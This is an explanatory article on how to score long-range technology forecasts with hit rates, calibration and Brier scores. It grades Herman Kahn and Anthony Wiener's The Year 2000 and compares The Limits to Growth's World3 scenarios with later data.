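# The Track Record of Grand Essays on the Future of Technology

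## What is a grand futures essay, and how can it be scored?

A grand futures essay is a book, report or essay that uses one central argument to forecast changes across many domains. The author picks a driving force, such as the railway, population growth or machine intelligence, and works out its effects on jobs, cities, governments and wars. These forecasts appeal to readers partly because their parts support one another and seem to leave hardly anything out. It is much less clear whether these qualities make a forecast deserve more belief than a modest guess about one thing, or only make it more persuasive. Testing this requires deciding which works count as grand futures essays and what would make one right.

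### The genre and its neighbours

A grand futures essay has a single governing argument, covers many domains, and makes claims about dates or magnitudes. A work without such claims may be deep, but it cannot turn out to be wrong.

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Origins of Futurism*, modern futurism began with a series of essays by the English novelist H. G. Wells, published as a book in 1901. In the second edition of *Anticipations*, Wells (1902) started with land transport because he thought a great deal depends on it, while it develops almost independently of politics. That is a core assumption, a premise on which most of a forecast's other claims depend. From it, Wells went on to the spread of cities, the future of democracy, warfare, the rivalry of languages and religion. In 1972, *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to trace population, food and industry on a finite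 planet. In 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, in which AI that speeds up AI research upends the economy and world politics within a few years.

Works like these mix several kinds of statement. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, at least with some probability. A conditional projection is a claim about what follows if a condition holds, for instance if birth rates stay where they are. If birth rates change, the projection is neither right nor wrong. A scenario is a course of events that the author describes as possible, with or without a stated probability. A manifesto describes a future in order to bring it about or prevent it, so its success depends more on influence than on foresight. Authors switch between these, often within a page. Wells called his book a "sincerely intended forecast" and, a few lines later, described it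 as a prospectus, a document used to sell shares, with the reader as prospective shareholder.

### Four ways of keeping score

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of gradable claims that a grader judges to have come true by their date. In 2007 Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, graded several dozen predictions from Wells's *Anticipations*. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, he found about 80 percent at least partly right and 60 percent "extremely accurate". These figures are impressive, but "partly right" leaves a lot to the grader's judgment. Wells correctly expected greater New York to grow, but he forecast 40 million people and it had 19 million when Crabtree was writing. A hit rate also ignores what an author failed to mention. Wells apparently never considered that women might take jobs in numbers nearly equal to men, and that omission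 doesn't lower his hit rate.

A hit rate also doesn't measure how sure the author was. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record of forecasts ten or more years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He pointed out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if the stated confidence was 50 percent and badly if it was 90 percent. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that come true. Good calibration is valuable but easy to fake. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of heads before every toss of a fair coin will be almost perfectly calibrated without providing any useful information.

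The Brier score, which Glenn W. Brier proposed in 1950, rewards a forecaster for being both calibrated and informative. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. For example, an invented essay, *The Fusion Century*, argues that cheap fusion power will remake Spain by 2040. It makes three claims about that year: a fusion plant will be selling electricity (probability 0.9), most Spanish farms will run on desalinated seawater (0.7), and Spain's population will have passed 60 million (0.2). Suppose that by 2040 the plant is selling electricity but the other two things have not happened. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the score is their average,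 0.18. The table compares this score with those from three other ways of answering the same questions.

| Forecaster | Plant | Farms | Population | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's author | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| The same author, with every doubt removed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Someone who answers 0.5 to everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| An informed engineer of the day | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
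| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

The doubtful author and the confident author have the same hit rate, since each thought two things likely and got one right. Their Brier scores are far apart, and the confident author does worse than someone who gives every prediction a 50% chance. This matters for grand futures essays because so many of their authors write in the confident style. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters rarely give probabilities and at most say "possibly" or "likely", so for most older works nobody can compute a Brier score and graders have to use hit rates.

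The engineer in the table provides a benchmark forecast, which is what a simple rule or an informed contemporary would have predicted. A score needs to be compared with this benchmark because an author can score well by predicting the obvious. Wells described his forecast of motor trucks, private cars and motor omnibuses as "fairly safe prophesying", because experimental motors were already everywhere.

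Whether a forecast shows skill can depend on the benchmark, meaning the simple rule we think a sensible person would have used at the time. Muehlhauser's list of precise old forecasts includes one from 1980 that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion. Compounding growth at 1.9 percent a year, roughly the pace of the early 1970s, would have given nearly 6.6 billion, a much larger error than the forecast's. Adding 75 million people a year, roughly the annual increase at the time, would have given about 6.0 billion, a smaller error than the forecast's.

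Grand futures essays are also hard to score because their claims depend on one argument, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If fusion never works, the Spanish farms and population boom probably won't happen either. A hundred claims from such a book may amount to only a handful of independent tests, and the hit rate may mostly reflect whether the author got the core assumption right.

### Coherence and coverage

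A forecast can be coherent in two senses. Narrative coherence is how well its parts fit together as a causal story. Probabilistic coherence is whether the forecaster's stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. Comprehensiveness is separate from both, and is how many domains, variables or links the forecast covers.

A story can be coherent even when its probabilities contradict each other. In *The Fusion Century*, cheap power makes fresh water cheap, cheap water revives the dry farmland of the south, and the revival draws people in until the population passes 60 million. The essay gives the population claim a probability of 0.2. Suppose it also gave this whole future a probability of 0.8. The whole future is a conjunction, a claim that several things will all happen, and a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts, so its probability can be at most 0.2.

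Changing the 80 percent to 15 would fix the arithmetic without changing the story or giving any reason to think that fusion will work. The author could also drop the causal links and give separate, sensible odds on fusion, birth rates, house prices, the monarchy and the next ten elections. The forecast would then be comprehensive and its probabilities consistent, but it would no longer tell a story. Or the author could keep only the fusion plant and the price of its electricity, which would make the argument coherent but leave it covering almost nothing.

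### Why fair scoring is difficult

The most common problem in scoring is ambiguous wording. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is debatable whether a chess computer qualifies. Even precise claims can be hard to grade. Scoring a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000 depends on what counts as a city, and the graders Muehlhauser commissioned still had to guess because their sources had no figures for exactly 2000.

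Other claims have no date. Wells wrote that large carrier companies using motor trucks would arise "sooner or later, no doubt". Such a claim can never be proved wrong, because it could always still come true. Conditional claims and hedges are hard to score for a similar reason. Wells assumed that the railways would fight the new motor roads, but added that they might instead tear up their rails and join in, or win passengers back with lower fares and luxurious carriages, so almost anything the railways did would have fit his forecast.

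Graders also decide which sentences count, and this can settle the result before anyone checks a fact. Wells predicted special roads for motor traffic, with the two directions separate and with bridges in place of level crossings. It is an uncanny description of a motorway, and Crabtree gave him credit for limited-access freeways. But in the same passage Wells had omnibus companies building these roads privately, and he imagined an Englishman reading in 1910 that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of them. Roads of this design did spread, decades later, and governments built most of them. One grader sees a brilliant hit here, and another sees a hit and two misses. (Graders of the same futurist do disagree, sometimes wildly.)

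Muehlhauser noticed that people who believe in long-range forecasting cite a few old predictions that look prescient, while people who don't believe in it cite a few that failed badly. The second group often cites Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) held that the book's basic message had only grown more important in forty years. That may be true, but the basic message had no date by which it could be checked, unlike the prediction of famines. We can't judge the genre from one notorious failure or one striking success. Choosing the works and writing down their claims before looking up what happened would avoid this cherry-picking, but almost nobody does it. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who wrote or funded even the most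 prominent long-range studies never went back to check them.

### "This was not a prediction"

Once the dates they wrote about have passed, authors often reply that they never meant to predict anything. Some books say so in advance, as *The Limits to Growth* and Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* did.

The reply is sometimes fair. A planner who lays out five incompatible futures doesn't expect all five to happen, so four of them shouldn't be marked as errors. The reply is also fair when the author has published probabilities and the story illustrates one outcome among them. *AI 2027* is a slightly awkward example. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explained that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI) from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because he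 still considered that the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and the mode is the single most likely year. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, has 2027 as a mode but is still 80 percent sure that it is the wrong year. Several newspapers missed this distinction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from early 2026, the AI Futures Project objected that reporters had compared its old modal year with its newer medians and had implied a confidence it never had. It also conceded that it had not displayed the old medians very prominently. A grader should score the probabilities rather than the story's date, though readers will predictably take a year in the title for the forecast.

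The defence fails when the author's own words contradict it. Wells opened by calling his forecast "very hypothetical", but by the time he discussed motor roads he was "absolutely convinced". A general disclaimer at the start does not cover a specific and emphatic claim made later, because the author asked readers to believe that claim. The defence also fails for an author who takes credit when a scenario comes true, because that treats the scenarios as predictions, and the ones that failed must then be counted too.

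Most cases lie somewhere between. The investment research firm Citrini Research wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) with Alap Shah as a market memo from June 2028. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" meant to prepare readers for "left tail risks", or unlikely but severe losses. The disclaimer is clear, and there is no reason to doubt it. Even so, the piece gripped Wall Street, as Fortune (2026) put it, and the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current economic data.

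Citadel's response points to parts of a scenario that one can test even when the disclaimer holds. The scenario's premises about the present can be checked now. So can its mechanism, which for Citrini is a loop with "no natural brake" in which firms replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and firms under pressure buy more AI. One can check whether firms that cut staff put the savings into AI, and whether spending falls where the layoffs are. Citrini's waypoints can be tested later. They are US job openings below 5.5 million in October 2026, unemployment at 10.2 percent in June 2028, and shares 38 percent below their peak. Missing a waypoint would count against this particular route to a crisis. It would be little evidence that Citrini was wrong to call the crisis possible, since someone warning of a tail risk should expect that the event probably won't happen.

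## How many of Herman Kahn's forecasts for the year 2000 came true?

Fewer than half of the technologies that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely by 2000 arrived on time. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) is unusually easy to check because it contains a hundred claims with the same deadline and some indication of how sure Kahn and Wiener were. Their population projections were mostly accurate. Their projections of which countries would be rich were right about Japan but badly wrong about the Soviet Union.

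Kahn was a physicist who made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research centre, and in 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000 in 1965 and asked him for a set of likely developments as a starting point for its members. The book grew out of that request. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a biographer of Kahn who considered the book "the fundamental text" of futurology.

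### The multifold trend and the standard world

Kahn and Wiener's main argument was that Western societies had been growing more secular and rational for centuries, and that this process drove most other changes. They called it the "multifold trend" and divided it into thirteen strands, including scientific knowledge, industry, affluence, population, cities, literacy and the capacity for mass destruction. In a lecture on the study, recorded in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, Kahn traced the trend back about a thousand years and said he would assume it continued for another thirty or so, which is the book's core assumption.

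Kahn and Wiener explained their method in an article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the journal Daedalus. They first picked out the trends that seemed likely to continue. They then divided the century into blocks of thirty-three years and listed the main events of each, to gauge how much changes in that time. Finally, they projected measurable things like population and gross national product (GNP). Together, these steps gave a "surprise-free" projection, the one that seemed less surprising than any other specific future. Naive extrapolation gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, but Kahn and Wiener assumed that growth would usually slacken and settled on 6.4 billion.

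The surprise-free projection leaves out major wars, revolutions, depressions and new mass movements. Kahn and Wiener knew this was unrealistic. Their own lists for 1900 to 1966 include two world wars, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression, and they doubted that anyone would have predicted most of it. They warned that a surprise-free projection could have a probability well under one in a hundred and still be the most likely of a thousand possibilities. The modal year in *AI 2027* has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

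Kahn and Wiener filled in this projection to make a "standard world" and then varied it in eight ways. Some variations had more cooperation between countries, some had countries turning inward, and some had more disorder. Two of them included "an eroded Communist movement", which looks prescient. But they assumed that the older nations' frontiers would change little, if at all, so every version had roughly the same map of Europe. In 1991 the Soviet Union split into fifteen countries.

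### Grading the hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* has three lists of technologies: a hundred that were "very likely" by 2000, twenty-five that were less likely but important, and ten radical possibilities that they did not expect. The first list can be judged as a prediction because it gives both a likelihood and a date, even though the book is usually defended as a set of scenarios.

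Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the first list independently. The grades were 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true), 2 ("Okay", a good prediction that came true), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops", just wrong) and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred were. The table gives the extremes.

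| Four best-rated forecasts | Four worst-rated forecasts |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to homes | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers and masers (the laser's microwave cousin) | Human hibernation for hours or days |

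Albright's study also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including materials, health, defence and aerospace. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than about half. By a rough count, fifteen to twenty of the hundred forecasts belong to that field. If 80 percent of those came true, only a little over a third of the others did.

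The judges differed greatly in how many items they accepted. They agreed most on plain claims like satellite broadcasting and least on vague ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any new kind of gym could satisfy. The low score surprised the futurist Andy Hines, since he and his colleagues had rated their own past forecasts at about 67 percent, so he regraded the list. He found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close, so the score depends heavily on whether the grader counts near misses.

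### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of the hundred items, one could find a responsible opinion that it had "a great likelihood" of being achieved by 2000, usually long before. They added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." This most naturally means that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true.

We can use this to work out a Brier score. Suppose they gave every item a probability of 0.9. For each of the 45 that came true, the squared gap is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. For each of the 55 that didn't, it is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is then

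(45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.45

Someone who knew nothing and gave every forecast a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25, which is much better. Muehlhauser notes that when untrained people say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to general knowledge questions, they are typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were right 45 percent of the time, so they were far more overconfident than untrained people.

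There is a milder reading. Perhaps they meant only that 90 to 95 of the items had "a great likelihood" of happening, which might mean anything from 65 to 90 percent. Some of the items are so radical that Muehlhauser found it hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of them. The milder reading helps less than one might think:

| Probability given to every item | Brier score if 45 of 100 come true |
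|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 |

Muehlhauser nevertheless prefers the harsher reading, because Kahn and Wiener introduced the twenty-five "less likely" items as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If all of those items are less likely than all of the hundred, then each of the hundred must be above 83 percent.

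This argument isn't conclusive, since Kahn and Wiener may have been happy for the two lists to overlap. But their article supports it, because they wrote there that innovation would "almost certainly occur" in all hundred areas. They also admitted that they included the last fifty items partly to show that one can produce a list of a hundred such innovations fairly easily. They probably never gave each item its own probability, such as nine chances in ten. But their readers still came away with "very likely" and "almost certainly", so a grader should hold Kahn and Wiener to those words.

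### No one knows what a good score would have been

Nobody in 1967 asked a group of informed people how likely each of the hundred innovations was. Without such a benchmark, Muehlhauser says, it is hard to tell whether 45 percent is a good result. Three of the four best-rated items concern lasers, business computers and satellites, which all existed when the book came out. An ordinary engineer of the day might have predicted their spread just as confidently, but might also have wrongly expected nuclear excavation.

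The closest thing to a contemporary opinion of the predictions is Kirkus Reviews' October 1967 review, *Toward the Year 2000*, which found them "often surprising but hardly breathtaking". This is one reviewer's impression of the whole book, so it can't serve as a benchmark. Asking experts now wouldn't help either, because they know what happened. The charge of overconfidence still holds, because someone who is "almost certain" of a hundred things and gets 45 of them right is badly calibrated, however hard the questions were.

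### Why computing did better

Albright attributes the success of the computing and communication forecasts to trends that were already visible in 1967. Components were steadily getting more capable and cheaper. Falling costs made new uses affordable and let more people experiment and contribute improvements, which pushed costs down further. The best-known of these trends is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. A forecaster who trusted it could estimate when a given use of computers would become cheap enough to spread.

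In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay noted that Kahn and Wiener foresaw electronic banking, fax machines and "two-way pocket phones", but pictured people at home using a terminal connected to a huge central computer. They did not expect processing to become so cheap that people would own computers.

Human hibernation had no record of gradual improvement to extend, because nobody had put a healthy person into hibernation for even an hour. Nuclear excavation was physically possible, and the United States blasted enormous craters with nuclear explosives in the 1960s, but it failed because the explosions also spread radioactive fallout. Kahn and Wiener had put it in a group of twenty-five items that many people would want governments to restrain. They seem not to have asked whether governments might do so, and kept all twenty-five on a list of near certainties. Cheap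 missile defence had to work against an opponent who could respond by building more missiles. Some items were possible but unpopular. Kay, writing in the late 1990s, gave automated grocery and department stores as an example: "technically feasible, but we don't want them".

A wider slowdown in progress also made the list less accurate. Kay observed that productivity in most rich countries grew more slowly in the twenty-five years after 1970 than in the twenty-five years before. Anyone who projected the earlier pace of change in transport, materials and medicine would have expected too much. The economist Paul Krugman, in *'Futurism' is in the past*, similarly judged Kahn and Wiener "mostly wrong" because there has been much less progress since 1970 than they expected. He also wrote, in a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, that they "didn't miss much". In other words, their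 list includes most of the developments in information technology that occurred, along with many forecasts that failed.

### Population, income and Japan

The population projections hold up well. The table compares some of the figures in Kahn and Wiener's article with rounded actual figures for 2000.

| | Projected (millions) | Actual (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6,400 | 6,100 | +5% |
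| China | 1,300 | 1,260 | +3% |
| India | 1,000 | 1,050 | −5% |
| United States | 320 | 282 | +13% |
| Soviet Union (later its successor states) | 350 | 290 | +21% |
| Japan | 120 | 127 | −6% |

The world figure is much closer than the naive figure of 7.2 billion, which was 18 percent too high. Population is easier to project than invention, since many of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1967. The figures for the United States and the Soviet Union are the least accurate in the table. Birth rates in both countries fell further than Kahn and Wiener had allowed for.

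Kahn and Wiener thought that US GNP per person, about $3,560 in 1965, might be anywhere from under $5,000 to over $15,000 by 2000, in 1965 dollars. This corresponds to annual growth of 1 to about 4 percent, a range so wide that only an extreme outcome would have fallen outside it. Figures that a reader posted at Econlib (2004) put growth in US output per person at about 2.2 percent a year over the twentieth century. At that rate, GNP per person would have reached about $7,600 by 2000. The actual figure was roughly $8,000, which was within the range, but Kahn and Wiener's best estimate for total GNP was close to the top of their range and far too optimistic.

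The forecasts also seem to have been too optimistic about leisure. According to SourceWatch's *Herman Kahn*, Kahn expected Americans to work an average of 1,100 hours a year by 2000, but the actual average was more than 1,800.

Kahn and Wiener's ranking of countries had some impressive successes. They expected South Korea and Taiwan to become mass-consumption societies, with incomes of roughly $1,500 to $4,000 per person in 1965 dollars. In 1960 South Korea's output per person was only about a tenth of the American level, according to The Public Purpose's *14 Nations*, yet by 2000 it was well within that range. Their great failure was the Soviet Union, which they put in the same "early postindustrial" class as Italy. Jamestown Foundation's *This Is Now, That Was Then* put Russia's expected income per person for 1999 at about 4 percent of the American figure. That exaggerates the gap because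 it uses the exchange rate just after the rouble collapsed in 1998, but no reasonable measure would put Russia level with Italy. The mistake distorted their overall forecast, because they expected about a fifth of humanity to live in postindustrial societies by 2000, and more than a third of those people were in the Soviet Union and its European allies.

Judged only by income in 2000, Kahn and Wiener's forecast for China was correct, but it missed the country's rapid growth, the most important economic event of the period. One of the surprises they explicitly ruled out of the standard world was "an economically dynamic China, with 10 per cent annual growth rate". The Globalist's *The U.S.-China Race*, using World Bank data, puts China's trend growth after 1980 at nearly 10 percent a year. The standard world placed China among the large, partially industrialized countries, with incomes of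 $200 to $600 in 1965 dollars. China was still near the bottom of that band in 2000 at market exchange rates, because its boom had started late and from a very low base.

The 1967 projection for Japan was bold and held up well. Japanese income was below $1,000 per person at the time, but Kahn and Wiener predicted that Japan would be in the richest class of countries in 2000. By the end of the 1970s, Japan had overtaken the United States in GNP per person on some measures, according to The Economist's *Land of the setting sun* (2009).

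Kahn went much further in *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), writing that Japan might well become the world's leading economic power by late in the century or early in the next, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power*. *Japan — The First Superstate?* (Aliber, 2002) describes the forecast as growth of 9 percent a year until 2000, which it says would leave the economy nearly 16 times its 1970 size. Compounding at 9 percent actually gives about 13 times. The economy grew to less than three times its 1970 size. From 1992 to 1997 it grew only about 1 percent a year, compared with 2.9 percent in the United States, according to the Cato Institute.

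The failure took a long time to show. Bloomberg Opinion's *China Could Outrun the U.S. Next Year. Or Never* notes that a newspaper in 1995 still put Japan within months of matching American GDP, partly because the yen was so strong. Someone grading Kahn that year could have concluded that he was right about Japan.

Japan's growth also complicates Albright's advice to look for sustained trends, because in 1970 it looked like one. Part of the growth came from adopting technology that richer countries already had, which was bound to get harder as Japan caught up. A careful forecaster in 1970 could have seen that growth would slow, but predicting when would have been much harder.

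## Has The Limits to Growth been borne out?

Kahn could not say when Japan's fast growth would end. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) addressed the same question for the whole world. Its best-known scenario matched the growth of population, food and industry fairly well for about forty years. But in that scenario industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015, and no such fall has occurred. The earlier match is also weak evidence about whether a collapse is still coming, because scenarios with very different endings look much the same until about 2020.

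Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote *The Limits to Growth* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the Club of Rome, a private group worried about the world's long-term problems. They argued that population and industry can't keep growing exponentially on a finite planet, and that growth will overshoot what the planet can support if people react to the warning signs too late. They worked this out with World3, a computer model that runs from 1900 to 2100. It grew out of World2, an earlier model by their MIT colleague Jay Forrester.

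### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. It treats the world as a single place, with no separate countries and no division between rich and poor.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues explain in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) that two feedback loops drive the growth. More people have more children, who start having children of their own 15 to 30 years later. More investment builds more factories, whose output allows still more investment. Land, resources and pollution eventually slow both loops, but only after a delay. With the original settings, for example, persistent pollution takes 20 years to have its effect, by which time industry has released another 20 years' worth.

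In the book's main scenario, the "standard run", the cost of extracting resources causes the collapse. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, describes the steps:

1. Population grows, and industry grows faster. While more than half of the original resources remain, mining and drilling need only about 5 percent of the world's capital.
2. Early in the 21st century the remaining share falls below half. What is left is harder to reach and process, so extraction takes more machinery. By the time 30 percent remains, it takes half of all capital.
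3. Industry can no longer replace its own worn-out machines, and industrial output per person starts to fall steeply in about 2015.
4. Farms get fewer supplies from industry while pollution damages their land. Food per person falls, and so do health and education services.
5. The death rate rises from about 2020. Population starts falling in about 2030, by roughly half a billion per decade, and average living standards return to those of the early 20th century.

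In this scenario, the trouble starts because resources become too expensive to extract, not because they run out. About half are still in the ground at that point.

### The scenarios

Gaya Branderhorst's 2020 Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared four of the 1972 book's twelve scenarios with real data. Branderhorst, who now publishes as Gaya Herrington, explained in an article for the Club of Rome that she chose these four because they cover a range of technological, social and resource conditions.

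| Scenario | Assumptions | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run, or business as usual (BAU) | The patterns of 1900–1970 continue | Collapse from scarce resources |
| Business as usual 2 (BAU2) | The same, with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution, somewhat later |
| Comprehensive technology | Very rapid progress in recycling, pollution control and farming | Late collapse in the 1972 version, moderate decline in the 2004 version |
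| Stabilized world | Similar technology, two-child families and limits on industrial growth | No collapse |

BAU2 shows why the book's title has "limits" in the plural. With twice the resources, industry grows for about another 20 years and produces so much pollution that harvests and health fail instead. The comprehensive technology scenario of 1972 assumed practically unlimited resources, 75 percent recycling, doubled farm yields and a quarter of the 1970 pollution per unit of output, yet growth eventually outweighed all of these gains.

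### What the book predicted

In every scenario in *The Limits to Growth*, the world economy is still growing in 2000, though many people believe the book predicted a collapse before then. Turner pointed this out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) and traced part of the confusion to a 1972 New York Times review, which treated a US Bureau of Mines estimate of when various minerals would run out as the book's own forecast. Later critics quoted one column from a table of resource lifetimes and ignored the next column, which allowed for larger reserves. By 2002 even the United Nations Environment Programme was repeating the mistake.

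Two closely related works did contain early dates. In Forrester's World2, the world's material standard of living peaks in 1990, according to a passage by the economist William Nordhaus reprinted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020). In the main scenario of *Beyond the Limits*, a 1992 sequel by three of the original authors, food per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40 percent over three decades, according to Nordhaus's *Lethal Model 2* (1992). The actual food supply rose from roughly 2,700 kilocalories per person per day in the mid-1990s to nearly 3,000 in the early 2020s. A 40 percent fall would have left about 1,600, which means mass starvation.

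The Limits to Growth (1972) described its graphs as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". They indicated how the system tends to behave, not exact values for particular years. But Nordhaus also quotes the book as saying that, without major changes, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and that the most probable result was a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline". That forecast runs to about 2072, so it's too early to grade, but we can check how the standard run has done so far.

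### Turner's comparisons

Graham Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, made the first systematic check in 2008. He compared the original book's standard run, comprehensive technology and stabilized world scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. MIT had tuned World3 only to data up to 1970, so this tested the model against data it had not been tuned to.

Turner scored each variable by the root-mean-square gap between model and data at five-year steps, divided by the average of the data. A score of 0.1 means that the model typically misses by about 10 percent. The standard run scored below 0.2 on everything except the death rate. By 2000 it was about 5 percent off on food per person and within 15 percent on industrial output per person. The other two scenarios projected far too much food and too many services.

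Some of this success was luck. The standard run overestimated both births and deaths, and the errors cancelled out to give nearly the right population. The match was also weakest for energy resources, where it mattered most. Turner estimated that between 76 and 91 percent of the original energy resources remained in 2000. The lower figure was slightly above the standard run's, and the higher one fitted the comprehensive technology scenario very well. If the lower estimate is extended into the future, extraction starts to require noticeably more capital in about 2030, well after the industrial decline in the standard run.

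Turner nevertheless became more alarmed. His 2008 paper placed the collapse around the middle of the century, but the abstract of *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* (2012) placed it "by about 2015". The dates differ partly because he changed what he counted as the collapse. In the standard run, industry falls years before population does. In his 2014 paper, which extended the comparison to 2010, he suggested that the financial crisis might be an early sign of collapse. But his industrial data stopped in 2007, before both the crisis and the predicted downturn.

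His best new evidence concerned oil. The energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy that a source yields divided by the energy needed to extract it. If machinery in the energy industry uses about as much energy as machinery elsewhere, then

share of capital needed for extraction ≈ 1 / EROI

Estimates of oil's energy return on investment ranged from 10 to 20, so extraction took 5 to 10 percent of capital. Turner took this as confirmation of World3, in which the share is similar when half of the resources are gone. But the steep rise in costs in World3 comes just after that point, so someone who expected no such rise would have predicted much the same share.

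### Rival futures with the same past

Branderhorst expected to find that the world was still following BAU. She compared the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, most of which ended between 2016 and 2018. For each variable, she identified the scenario closest to the data, counting a tie for each scenario in it. She also repeated Turner's comparison with the 1972 version. The table shows the number of variables on which each scenario fitted best.

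| Comparison | BAU | BAU2 | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world | No clear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's 2014 paper, 1972 version | 6 | – | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 1972 version | 3 | – | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 2004 version | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

BAU2 and comprehensive technology now fitted the data best, replacing BAU. Branderhorst could not tell which of the two fitted better because they had barely diverged, even though BAU2 ends in collapse and comprehensive technology in a moderate decline. She warned that one more year of data could change some of the results. The journal version, *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021), drew wide attention, although its main result was that it was too early to tell from the data which of these futures was coming.

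This problem follows from the way World3 works. Suppose that the total amount of resources used so far grows by 3.5 percent a year, and that extraction becomes expensive once half of the original stock has gone. If the stock is twice as large, the expensive phase begins after one more doubling of total use. At 3.5 percent a year, a doubling takes

ln 2 / 0.035 ≈ 20 years

Until the smaller stock is half gone, extraction takes 5 percent of capital in both worlds, so they have practically the same factories, farms and people. No amount of data from this period could show which world we live in. A good fit during the growth phase supports the growth part of the model, but it can't show that the growth will end in a collapse.

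Turner and Branderhorst compared World3's scenarios with one another, but neither checked whether extending the trends of the 1960s in a straight line would have done as well.

Branderhorst also compared how much each variable had changed over the latest five years, which gives some evidence about the turning point. All four scenarios came within 13 percent of the actual level of food per person, but they showed it already falling while the real supply was still rising. In BAU, industrial output per person had stalled or begun to shrink, while in reality it was still growing. The scenarios therefore predicted the first signs of the downturn poorly, even though they matched levels well, which decades of growth had largely determined.

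### The 2023 recalibration

Arjuna Nebel and his colleagues at the Cologne University of Applied Sciences used a computer program to fit World3 as closely as possible to the recent past, as recorded in eight data series, most of them covering fifty years. The program could change 35 parameters. It started from BAU2, varied one parameter at a time, kept any change that reduced the total error, and repeated this until the improvements became very small. The errors below use a measure like Turner's, and the total gives more weight to the more reliable series.

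| | BAU | BAU2 | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.332 | 0.347 | 0.272 |
| Population | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 1.546 | 0.474 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.387 | 0.337 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 1.010 | 0.619 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 0.991 | 1.108 |
| Resources | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.757 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.178 |

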